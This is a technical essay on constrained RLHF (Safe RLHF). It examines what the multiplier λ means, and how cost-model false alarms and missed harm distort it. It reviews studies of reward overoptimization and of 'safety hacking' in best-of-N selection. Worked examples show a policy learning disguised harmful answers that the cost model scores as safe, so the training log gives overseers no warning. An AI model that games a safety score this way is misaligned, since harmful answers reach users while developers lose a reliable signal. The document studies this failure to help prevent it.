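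In this form, RAD is never stricter than a limit on average cost. If a model's average cost is 10 points below the starting model's, the gaps where its cost is lower must add up to at least 10. Chittepu and colleagues state that the RAD condition guarantees a 10-point fall in average cost only if the gaps where the model's cost is higher vanish, which they say typically happens near the end of training.

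They also weight the gaps so that improvements among the answers with the highest costs count more. One version, based on a risk measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR), counts only the worst 10% of answers. If all the weight were on the worst quarter in the table, the models that only lowered the costs of safe answers would have a sum of zero, and the model with fewer unsafe answers would have a sum of 6. Weighting can therefore prevent lower costs on safe answers from offsetting harmful ones, but the result is still in cost points.

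### RAD's results

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings of RAD and with Safe RLHF, using three random seeds for each. The starting model's average cost was about zero, so they gave Safe RLHF a matching budget of −10. They used the cost model from training to classify answers as safe or unsafe, and the reward model to measure helpfulness. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial harmful requests, they used GPT-4o-mini to pick the less harmful of two responses.

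| RAD weighting | Safe answers | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF | HarmBench win / tie / loss against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% | similar | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| One high quantile (VaR) | 88% | lower | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| Worst 10% (CVaR) | 97% | lower | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| Linear | 94% | lower | 34% / 37% / 29% |
| Wang | 96% | similar | 25% / 50% / 26% |
| Power | 96% | similar | 30% / 49% / 21% |
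| Exponential | 96% | similar | 28% / 52% / 20% |

Safe RLHF gave safe answers 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the starting model. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD consistently produces more safe answers than Safe RLHF, but the uniform and VaR versions produced slightly fewer on average, with wide variation between seeds. The uniform version also did no better on HarmBench, as expected from a condition no stricter than the average. The power and exponential weightings had the clearest leads on HarmBench, without losing helpfulness. The evidence therefore favors giving more weight to the highest-cost answers, with little support for the unweighted condition.

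The CVaR model had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF's model, but the cost model classified a larger share of the CVaR model's answers as safe. Judged by those classifications, a limit on average cost would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

Tail limits can greatly reduce performance, however. When Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter limit on simulated robots navigating among dense hazards, performance fell towards zero, yet the cost in the worst tenth of episodes was still more than five times the budget. On two simulated walking and running tasks, a tail limit and a lower budget for the average each brought the worst tenth within budget and kept performance high. They suggest that the outcome depends on how often a policy can be safe and successful at once. For a language model, that would mean a tail limit reduces helpfulness only slightly where safe answers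 can still be useful, and much more where refusing is the only safe answer.

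## How errors in the cost model enter the price

If the units are fixed, the optimizer applies λ as logged, and safe answers can't offset harmful ones, then λ is the reward lost by lowering the average cost score by one point. Whether λ is also a price of harm depends on how much true harm is removed when the score falls by one point.

### The price of a unit of true harm

When a developer tightens the budget slightly, the model exchanges some responses for others with lower scores. Let $\Delta C$ be the resulting fall in the average score and $\Delta H$ the fall in average true harm. The exchange costs $\lambda\,\Delta C$ in reward, net of the KL penalty, so each unit of true harm avoided costs

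$$\text{price of true harm} = \lambda\,\frac{\Delta C}{\Delta H}.$$

For the best policy at a given λ, this ratio has an exact form. Raising λ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes the log-probability of each response by $-\varepsilon\,(C - \bar{C})/\beta$, where $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of the model's responses to that prompt. The average score therefore falls at the rate $\mathrm{Var}(C)/\beta$. By the same calculation, average true harm falls at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}(C,H)/\beta$, and so

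$$\text{price of true harm} = \lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{\mathrm{Cov}(C,H)}.$$

The fraction is one divided by the slope of the straight line that best predicts harm $H$ from the score, fitted to the model's current responses to the same prompt. If the slope is positive but shallow, avoiding harm requires giving up a lot of reward. If it is zero, lowering the score avoids no harm, and if it is negative, lowering the score causes harm. Training has no access to $H$, so λ contains no information about the slope.

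In the two-answer example, the full answer has reward 2 and cost +1, the cautious answer has reward 0 and cost −1, and λ is 1 at a budget of 0. If every full answer is harmful, replacing one with a cautious answer avoids one harmful answer and lowers the reward by 2, so the price is 2 units of reward per harmful answer avoided.

### False alarms

Now suppose that half of the prompts only sound dangerous. Full answers to them are harmless, but the cost model still scores them +1. The training signals are unchanged, so λ is still 1 and the model still gives full answers half the time. But avoiding one harmful answer now requires replacing two full answers on average, which gives up 4 units of reward.

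An accurate cost model, which scores the harmless full answers −1, can produce the same λ and the same number of harmful answers:

| | With false alarms | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0 | −0.5 |
| λ (β = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Full answers to dangerous prompts | 50% | 50% |
| Full answers to harmless prompts | 50% | 88% |
| Average reward | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Reward given up per harmful answer avoided | 4 | 2 |

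False alarms can also raise λ if the model has no lower-scoring answer to switch to. Suppose that half of all prompts are two-answer prompts and the other half get only refusals, which the cost model wrongly scores 0.7. To keep the overall average score at 0, answers to the two-answer prompts must average −0.7. The share of full answers to those prompts then falls to 15%, and λ rises to 1.87.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports similar scores for refusals. When a user asks how to get sensitive information from government databases through social engineering, the reply refuses and calls the practice dangerous and unethical, and Safe RLHF's cost model scores it 0.70. A refusal to help move people across borders undetected scores 0.68, and an explanation of how forensic laboratories detect poison scores 0.60. Human reviewers labeled all three safe. They labeled a reply about smuggling information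 past state surveillance unsafe, and it scored 0.84, only 0.04 above the harmless lock-picking reply.

The paper used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful prompts, to test whether the cost model reacts to alarming words rather than to meaning. Among Safe RLHF's replies, human judges accepted 221 answers to the harmless prompts and 179 refusals of the harmful ones. The cost model accepted only 18 of the 250 replies to harmless prompts and 14 of the 200 replies to harmful ones, so it rejected about 93% of each group. Sensitivity to alarming words could cause this, but so could scores that are too high for all replies. A better test would change the alarming words and keep the meaning.

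The paper's false-alarm rates are also hard to reconcile with Safe RLHF's own results. On 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF's test data, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* found that the cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses and 422 of the 466 safe ones, an accuracy of 58%. Dai and colleagues reported about 86% for their unified cost model. Even if all its errors were false alarms, it would flag only about 142 safe responses in 1,000. A cutoff below the cost model's intended zero point would explain the difference, because it would flag every unsafe response and most of the safe ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* was also comparing a rival's cost model with its own. Its rates are therefore unconvincing, although the individual false alarms, especially the refusals, are convincing.

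Replacing only the cost model gives more useful evidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* trained two models with the same Lagrangian method, one with Safe RLHF's cost model and one with its own, and had people judge their replies to the 200 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench. With the new cost model, the share of safe replies rose from 57.0% to 71.0%, and the share of replies both safe and helpful rose from 47.0% to 64.5%. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, found a similar rise in safe replies, from 53.0% to 68.0%. The new cost model's scores run from 0 to 1, so the limit may have been stricter. But the share of safe replies that were also helpful rose from 82% to 91%, which a stricter limit alone would probably not have caused. The new cost model also started from a chat model that already had safety training, so its design may not explain all of the improvement.

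### What the accuracy figures imply

Dai and colleagues tested each cost model on held-out data in two ways:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the score matches the safety label | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |
| More harmful response gets the higher score | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |

Label accuracy doesn't show whether the cost model's errors are false alarms or missed harm. Suppose half of 1,000 responses are harmful and the cost model gets 141 wrong, as in the third round. If all 141 are false alarms, 22% of the flagged responses are harmless. If all are missed harm, 28% of the harmful responses are classified as safe.

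Ranking accuracy affects the price more directly, because training replaces one response with another to the same prompt. If the two responses in each pair differ by one unit of harm, and a quarter of the replacements choose the more harmful one, then 100 replacements avoid 75 units of harm and add 25. The net reduction is 50 units instead of 100, so the price of true harm doubles.

This probably overstates the problem, because the annotators often disagreed. If each annotator sided with the majority about 79% of the time, as their agreement rate suggests, even a perfect cost model would match only 79% of individual judgments. A model that matches 75% would agree with the majority on about 93% of pairs, and the price would rise by only about 15%. Errors are also more likely when two responses differ little in harm, where they matter less.

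Both estimates assume that the trained model's responses resemble the held-out ones. That assumption is risky because training favors responses with a high reward and a low score from the cost model, and harmful responses that it misses can have both.

### Missed harm

Human reviewers for *Certifiable Safe RLHF* found that both cost models missed harm in a sample of 1,000 replies from Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF's own cost model passed 94 replies as safe, of which 8 were unsafe. The newer cost model passed 786, of which 72 were unsafe. The newer model raised far fewer false alarms, but about 9% of the replies each model passed were unsafe.

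A small rate of missed harm can have a large effect on λ. Suppose the two-answer example also has a third answer, a disguised harmful one with the full answer's reward of 2 and the cautious answer's cost of −1. It might give the same dangerous instructions as the full answer, but in the form of a safety warning. The starting model gives the disguised answer 1% of the time and each of the other two 49.5% of the time. The budget is 0.

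Write $p_F$, $p_C$ and $p_D$ for the trained model's shares of full, cautious and disguised answers. When the budget binds, the average score is zero:

$$p_F - p_C - p_D = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_F = \tfrac12.$$

The formula for the best policy gives the ratios between the shares. The disguised and cautious answers have the same score, so λ cancels from their ratio, which depends only on the starting shares, the reward difference and β:

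$$r = \frac{p_D}{p_C} = \frac{0.01}{0.495}\,e^{2/\beta}, \qquad\qquad \frac{p_F}{p_C} = e^{(2-2\lambda)/\beta}.$$

Because $p_F = p_C + p_D$, the second ratio must equal $1 + r$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{\beta}{2}\ln(1+r), \qquad\qquad \text{harmful share} = p_F + p_D = \frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac{r}{1+r}.$$

| β | λ | Full | Disguised | Cautious | Harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
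| 1 | 0.93 | 50% | 6.5% | 43.5% | 56.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 50% | 26.2% | 23.8% | 76.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 50% | 49.2% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 50% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Without the disguised answer, λ would be 1 and half the answers would be harmful at every β. Once it is included, stronger optimization makes nearly every answer harmful, although the average score still equals the budget. As β approaches zero, λ is approximately 1.95β, so it also approaches zero.

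The cost model in this example is very accurate by the usual test, giving the wrong sign to only 1% of the starting model's answers. At β = 0.25, however, it gives the wrong sign to 49% of the trained model's answers.

The price of true harm rises as λ falls. At β = 1, tightening the budget replaces full answers with cautious ones 87% of the time, and the price is 2.1 per harmful answer avoided. At β = 0.25, the replacement is cautious only 1.6% of the time and disguised otherwise. λ nearly halves, but the price rises to 59. Only 2 of the 59 is lost reward. The rest is KL penalty, which the model incurs by moving towards an answer that the starting model rarely gave.

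These figures describe the optimum, which a real training run may not reach. Training can reinforce a disguised answer only after sampling it, so a very rare one might never become common.

### Why a falling multiplier is ambiguous

Suppose we replace the disguised answer with one that is helpful and harmless, such as a clear explanation of the danger that leaves out the instructions. If the new answer has the same reward of 2, score of −1 and starting share of 1%, every equation above stays the same. At each β, training therefore ends with the same λ, average reward, average score and KL divergence as before.

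| At β = 0.25 | Third answer is harmful | Third answer is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Average reward | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Average score | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answers | 99.2% | 50% |
| Price per harmful answer avoided | 59 | 0.97 |

A falling λ can therefore mean that, without giving up much reward, the model has learned either to avoid harm or to get low cost scores for harmful answers. We can't tell which from the training log, because every number in it comes from the learned scores or from the model's own probabilities. Someone has to read the answers or measure their harm in another way.

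### One multiplier for every prompt

When the policy exploits the cost model's errors on some prompts, the penalty for harm weakens on other prompts too, because Safe RLHF adjusts a single λ based on the average cost score over all prompts.

Suppose half the prompts allow the disguised answer and the other half allow only the full answer and the cautious one. The budget of 0 applies to the average over all prompts, and β is 0.25. Low scores are easy to reach on the prompts with the disguised answer, which leaves room in the budget for high scores elsewhere. λ settles at 0.74. On the prompts with only two answers, where the cost model makes no mistakes, the share of harmful answers rises from 50% to 89%.

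The effect is limited because λ stops falling once extra full answers have brought the average score back up to the budget. But this limit depends on the score, so harm can keep rising if the score doesn't rise with it.

If the scores are accurate, the same mechanism is useful because it keeps training from sacrificing helpfulness for more harmlessness than the budget requires. Dai and colleagues report that in the third round, when the model was already fairly safe, training mostly maintained its harmlessness. Du and colleagues saw λ rise while the measured cost was over the limit and fall once it was under.

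*IR$^3$* (2026), a paper on how language models exploit learned rewards, calls such a multiplier an "automatic thermostat". It applies the multiplier to a score for exploitation rather than harm, but the comparison fits both. A thermostat responds only to its thermometer, so if the thermometer is next to a radiator, the rest of the house gets cold.

### What the theory guarantees

Some safety guarantees for constrained training cover only the learned score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* addresses the risk that the trained model exceeds its limit on average harmfulness, as measured by the cost model. The main theorem of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* shows that a large enough fixed penalty keeps the average score within a chosen distance of the limit. In the three-answer example, the average score meets the limit exactly even though 99% of answers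 are harmful.

A guarantee about true harm has to account for where the trained model's answers come from. Let $C^*$ be the score that an error-free cost model would give. For any prompt, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C^* - C]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\;\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(C^* - C)^2\big]\;}.$$

The left side is the error in the trained model's average score. The first factor on the right equals 1 if training changes nothing, and it grows as the trained model concentrates on answers the starting model rarely gave. The second factor is the cost model's average squared error on the starting model's answers, which a held-out test could estimate.

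In the three-answer example at β = 0.25, the cost model scores the disguised answer −1 instead of +1. The squared error is 4 on 1% of the starting model's answers, or 0.04 on average. The first factor is 24.7, so the error in the trained model's average score can be at most 0.99, and the actual error is 0.98.

An appendix to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses similar quantities to study best-of-N selection, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the best combined score. Its bound on how far scoring errors can distort the selection grows with N, because each extra answer is another chance to select one that the cost model has scored wrongly.

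Du and colleagues derive a bound for full constrained training. They assume that annotators' comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model with an unknown true cost function, and they bound how far the trained model's average true cost can exceed the limit. Four kinds of error contribute:

| Source of error | What makes it smaller |
|---|---|
| Alternating updates of the model and λ | More rounds of training |
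| Estimating the model's average cost for the λ update | More sampled responses and more safety labels for each |
| Learning costs from comparisons | Comparisons that cover the responses of the trained and the best models |
| Learning rewards from comparisons | The same for helpfulness |

The third source is missed harm. Its size depends on how well the comparison data cover the responses the trained model gives, so accuracy on the original data isn't enough. For a response that appears in no comparison, the coverage factor is $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, where γ is a positive constant in the analysis. The bound multiplies this factor by a number larger than $\sqrt{\gamma}\,C_{\max}$, where $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible true cost. The product exceeds $C_{\max}$ for any γ, so the bound guarantees nothing about a model that gives only such responses.

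Real language models are almost always in this position, because the analysis treats every response as unrelated to every other, so rewording a covered response is enough to make it uncovered. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible prompts and responses. With tens of thousands of possible tokens at each of up to 512 positions, the number of prompts and responses has more than 2,000 digits. The theorem shows which factors matter, but nobody can use it to certify a particular model.

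The analysis also relies on a safeguard that the experiments leave out. In theory, the algorithm updates λ from fresh human labels. It samples responses from the current model, asks people several times whether each is safe, and converts the share of unsafe labels into a cost. In the three-answer example at β = 0.25, people would recognize the disguised answers as harmful, so λ would climb to its cap and alert the developers. The higher λ wouldn't fix the problem, because the learned costs would still rate disguised and cautious answers as equally safe, and no λ would bring the harmful share below 98%. Because human labels are expensive, Du and colleagues instead updated λ from the released Beaver unified cost model in their experiments. If the model being trained gives harmful answers that this cost model rates as safe, λ falls and the developers get no warning.

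False alarms can also undermine earlier guarantees. Du and colleagues note that the guarantee of Huang and colleagues assumes that the best policy stays within the limit under the learned cost model. This assumption is hard to verify, and it fails if the cost model flags enough of that policy's harmless answers.

Du and colleagues also analyze an online version of their algorithm, which collects new comparisons during training. It rewards the model for giving responses that the existing comparisons cover poorly, so that people can judge them. The resulting bound doesn't depend on how well the original data cover the model's responses, but the number of training rounds has to be large compared with the number of possible prompts and responses, which is just as unrealistic. The more modest practical implication is that comparisons collected on the trained model's own answers can correct errors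 that training has begun to exploit and that comparisons collected beforehand may miss.

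## Evidence of exploitation, and what limits it

The three-answer example showed that training can exploit a cost model's errors without any warning sign in λ. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in practice, but most existing ones concern reward models, and the few on learned safety scores study filters instead of constrained training.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

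Observing overoptimization requires a trustworthy judgment of the model's responses at every stage of training, and human judgments are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labeled pairs of responses, a second reward model (the proxy) learned from those labels, and optimization then used only the proxy's score. Because scoring a response with the gold model costs little, the researchers could compare the two scores throughout optimization.

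As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the starting model as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted a simple formula for each of two methods, best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning:

$$\text{gold}_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(u - v\,d), \qquad \text{gold}_{\text{RL}} = d\,(u - v\log d).$$

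The constants $u$ and $v$ differ between the methods and change smoothly with the size of the proxy. The gold score peaks at $d = u/2v$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{u/v - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Larger language models gained less from optimization than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at about the same distance, and the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same.

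Later work has confirmed the pattern. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) notes that larger proxies and more data help but are not always feasible. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the same rise and fall occurs in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a reward model. It also notes that earlier work had mostly not examined how far a given set of comparisons allows training to move from the starting model. In 2026, Lambert still describes the reward as "at best a proxy objective".

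If a cost model behaved this way, then even with a constant λ, the price of true harm, $\lambda\,\Delta C/\Delta H$, would grow without limit near the peak, where further reductions in the score avoid almost no harm. Beyond the peak, further reductions would add harm.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, studied which responses the proxy misjudges. They trained a gold model with 8 billion parameters and proxies with 0.8 to 2.7 billion, then used the proxies to train Alpaca-7B. They called a response unsupported if it contained a token that the proxy's training data made implausible in its context. The share of unsupported responses grew during training. The researchers also paired each response with one from the starting model. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses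 but only 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones.

The previous section gave a rough estimate of the price of true harm, assuming that each wrong ranking adds as much harm as a right one removes. By that estimate, the price would be 1.9 times as high with a cost model that is 75.91% accurate as with a perfect one, and 6.2 times as high at 58.10% accuracy. A cost model's accuracy may fall by a different amount, but a held-out test on familiar responses would not detect the drop.

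A shared weakness of these studies is that the gold model is itself a learned score. Dai, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its ratings are more consistent than people's.

### Multipliers that hold a score in place

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) used multipliers to prevent overoptimization. According to Dai, Chen and colleagues, developers first run experiments to find the point at which each reward model's score stops being informative. Training then keeps each score from passing that point while keeping the trained model close to the starting model.

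The multipliers in this method don't measure how much people value anything. For example, if training minimizes KL divergence while holding a score at its threshold, the multiplier is the extra KL divergence needed to raise the score by one point. Constrained RLHF already treats the harm score similarly, because λ falls once the average cost is below the budget.

When Dai, Chen and colleagues retested the method, it kept the proxy score near the threshold as intended, but the gold score continued to change. They conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to show where overoptimization begins. They were comparing the method with their own, which did better, and they also found the earlier method's training unstable. Still, their result parallels the problem with a budget on harm, where the learned cost can stay at the developer's limit while the actual harm changes.

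### Repeated rounds

Developers often repeat the cycle with comparisons of the current model's responses, as in Safe RLHF. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four such rounds with a very small language model (410 million parameters), proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a gold model of 7 billion.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth round it stayed positive at those distances, provided that each round restarted from the original model. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank with each round, but the improvement leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Average scores also understated the overoptimization, since the distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again at high KL divergence in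 every round.

Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the newest ones. Restarting the language model from the original version also worked much better than continuing from the previous round's model. When Wolf and colleagues continued that way, the model overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds.

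Safe RLHF continued training from the previous round's model and still reduced harm over its three rounds, so this approach does not always give bad results. Its models were also much larger than the ones Wolf and colleagues used.

### Safety hacking

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a learned safety score directly. The paper's system leaves the language model unchanged. It draws N responses to a prompt, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining response with the highest reward. Safety hacking occurs when the returned response passes the filter but is unsafe.

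This happens in two steps, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination and amplification. First, the filter lets some unsafe responses through. The reward model then ranks the responses that passed, and if it scores the unsafe ones higher, they become much more common among the returned responses than among the candidates.

How strong the amplification is depends on the highest rewards in each group. For any reward level $t$, let $s$ be the share of the language model's responses that are safe, pass the filter and score above $t$. Let $u$ be the share that are unsafe, pass the filter and score above $t$. If the N draws include at least one high-scoring unsafe response and no high-scoring safe one, the system has to return an unsafe response. If they include at least one high-scoring safe response and no high-scoring unsafe one, it has to return a safe response. The probability of safety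 hacking therefore lies between two bounds:

$$(1-s)^N - (1-s-u)^N \;\le\; P(\text{unsafe}) \;\le\; 1 - (1-u)^N + (1-u-s)^N.$$

Suppose 1% of all responses are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe response that passes. At that reward level, $s = 0$ and $u = 0.01$, so the lower bound is $1 - 0.99^N$. The system returns an unsafe response at least 63% of the time with 100 draws and at least 99% of the time with 500.

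That condition is demanding because it requires that no safe response score as high. If 0.1% of responses were safe and scored above the same level, the lower bound would be 57% with 100 draws and only 60% with 500. But the probability of returning an unsafe response still approaches 1 as N grows if high rewards become sufficiently more common among unsafe responses than among safe ones.

A filter can have a small average error and still be exploited. Wachi and colleagues prove this with a model that has only two possible responses, an unsafe one with small probability ε and a safe one otherwise. The filter scores the unsafe response exactly at its passing mark $b$, when the correct score is 0, and the reward model scores it slightly too high. The filter's root-mean-square error is then $b\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With ε = 0.001 and $b$ = 0.95, this is only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the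 system returns the unsafe response whenever it appears among the draws, which happens 95% of the time with 3,000 draws.

In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, drawing more responses did harm only because the reward model sometimes overrated unsafe ones by a wide margin. In the simulation, 39% of responses were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The safe responses had a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors were five times as large for the unsafe ones. With one draw, 2.3% of returned responses were unsafe. With 8,192 draws, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When the researchers made the errors equally large in both groups, safety hacking disappeared by 32 draws.

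They then tested real models on 714 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, drawing 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B. The main filter was Llama Guard 3, and the reward model was Beaver, which Dai and colleagues released with Safe RLHF. They used a separate classifier from HarmBench to determine which responses were really unsafe. The percentages exclude cases where the filter rejected every response.

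| Filter and reward model | Unsafe, N = 1 | Unsafe, N = 256 | Of which: no safe candidate | Of which: unsafe outscored safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With Beaver, drawing more candidates made unsafe responses more common, and nearly all of them were selected because they outscored a safe candidate. Over the same range, the Beaver score rose while GPT-5-mini's rating of the responses' safety and usefulness fell. The increase with Llama Guard, about four percentage points, is real but far smaller than in the simulation, where an unsafe response became nearly certain.

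Replacing Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, reversed the trend, although the candidates and the filter's decisions stayed the same. This may be partly because Safe RLHF's annotators judged helpfulness separately from harm, so Beaver should, by design, give a thorough answer to a dangerous question a high score. Constrained RLHF uses this kind of reward model and relies on the cost model to counteract those high scores, so the Beaver rows are closer to constrained RLHF than the Skywork row is.

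The study has no multiplier for harm, so any conclusion about λ is an inference. In constrained training, as in the study, harmful responses with low cost scores compete with safe ones on reward. Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between proxy and gold scores under best-of-N and reinforcement learning, which gives some reason to expect the same effect in constrained training. The percentages may not be the same, because constrained training limits average cost instead of filtering each response, and λ changes as the scores change. If training came to favor harmful responses with low cost scores, λ would fall, as in the three-answer example.

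### The missing experiment

A brief literature search found no experiment that tracks λ, or a Bradley-Terry cost score, against independent harm labels as optimization increases, though a fuller search might find one.

The closest evidence of exploitation comes from Chittepu and colleagues, who found that Beaver cost scores and GPT-4o-mini's ratings disagreed as λ varied. This could be a sign of exploitation, but GPT-4o-mini barely distinguished harmlessness from helpfulness. Human reviewers for *Certifiable Safe RLHF* checked cost scores against their own labels, but only for replies from one finished model, not at successive stages of training.

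In Peng and colleagues' results, both the cost model and GPT-4o judged more of Alpaca-7B's responses safe after Safe RLHF training, and the gap between the shares they judged safe nearly doubled, from 20 to 39 percentage points. Some of the apparent safety gain may therefore come from exploiting the cost model. However, the two judged responses to mostly different prompts, and GPT-4o's may have been harder, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of exploitation.

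### Staying close to the starting model

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty limited exploitation less than expected. The penalty is meant to keep the language model near responses that the learned scores handle well, and in their experiments it could stop a model from moving too far. But at a given KL divergence, adding the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score.

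One problem with a KL penalty is that it penalizes distance from the starting model, not from the data used to train the reward or cost model. Dai, Chen and colleagues developed a method that instead assigns the lowest possible value to tokens that the reward model's data do not support. They found that models trained with a KL penalty overoptimized at shorter distances from the starting model than models trained with their method.

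Exploitation can also be cheap in KL terms. Suppose that 1% of the starting model's responses exploit an error, and training raises their share to 50% without changing anything else. The KL divergence is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.6 \text{ nats}.$$

Wolf and colleagues' models moved more than a hundred times as far, so a KL limit loose enough to allow that much training would easily allow this exploit.

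Wachi and colleagues propose limiting a stricter measure, which they call coverage. Let $\pi_{\text{pass}}$ be the starting model's distribution over responses that pass the filter, and let κ be the unsafe share of those responses. For any policy π that gives only responses that pass,

$$\big|P_\pi(\text{unsafe}) - \kappa\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{(D-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}, \qquad D = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{pass}}(y)}.$$

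$D$ is like the first factor in the previous section's error bound, but measured against $\pi_{\text{pass}}$ instead of the starting model. If κ is 1% and $D$ is at most 2, no more than 11% of the policy's responses can be unsafe, however many candidates the system draws. With the same κ, $D$ would have to be about 25 before the unsafe share could reach 50%.

In the simulation, a method that controls $D$ kept the unsafe share between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. Weakening the control to a fiftieth of its strength let the share reach 15% at the largest N. But with Skywork on the real prompts, the method returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection. Skywork tended to rank safe responses higher, and the control also reduced the effect of that ranking.

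Neither remedy corrects the cost model's errors on the starting model's responses. The previous section gave the price of true harm as $\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(C)/\mathrm{Cov}(C,H)$, calculated over the current model's responses. As β grows, the current model approaches the starting model, so the fraction approaches its value on the starting model's responses. The price therefore still reflects false alarms and missed harm among ordinary responses. A larger β also puts more of the KL penalty into λ, which adds one distortion while reducing another.

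### Pessimistic scores

Another approach is to lower a response's score when the score is uncertain. Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts badly on unusual responses, so its error indicates how unfamiliar a response is. They subtracted a multiple of this error from the reward before choosing the best of N responses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

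| Test | Reward only | Unfamiliarity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

Pessimism greatly reduced the losses at large N. The small network was trained on GSM8K alone, yet on the other two tests it did best without any help from the reward model. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model's top choice out of 512 was almost always wrong, so any method that ignored the reward model had an advantage.

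Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build pessimism into the reward model. They repeatedly find the responses it rates highest and train it to rate them lower relative to ordinary responses, while still requiring it to fit the human comparisons. On a summarization task, the chosen summaries beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0%. A language model they then trained without a KL penalty moved far from its starting point and still performed well, which supports their argument that KL penalties can restrict some responses too much and others too little.

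Ensembles are a simpler kind of pessimism, in which developers train several reward models and either use the lowest score or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. Dai, Chen and colleagues found that overoptimization still occurred with ensembles of four, and they suggest that all the models in an ensemble can overrate the same unfamiliar responses.

For harm, pessimism means raising the cost of unfamiliar responses. Let $U$ be the measure of unfamiliarity and $k$ its weight. Training then treats $C + kU$ as the cost, and the price of true harm becomes

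$$\lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(C + kU)}{\mathrm{Cov}(C + kU,\,H)}.$$

If unfamiliar responses are often harmful and the cost model misses them, the denominator grows, and the price can fall for a given λ. If unfamiliarity is unrelated to harm and to the original score, the price rises by the factor $1 + k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(U)/\mathrm{Var}(C)$, because the model gives up reward to avoid responses that are merely unusual. In both cases λ is the price of a mixture of harm and unfamiliarity, and it depends on the developer's choice of the weight $k$.

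Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox*, a workshop paper, that caution can worsen reward hacking. They tested a cautious starting model rather than pessimistic scores. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on comparisons, varying how strongly training held it to a reference model. They then trained each version further on the average score of three small reward models and measured its accuracy on GSM8K. To measure reward hacking, they summed the gap between reward and accuracy over the parts of the run where reward was higher. The total was 31.1 for the least cautious version, and 43.0 and 145.8 for the other two.

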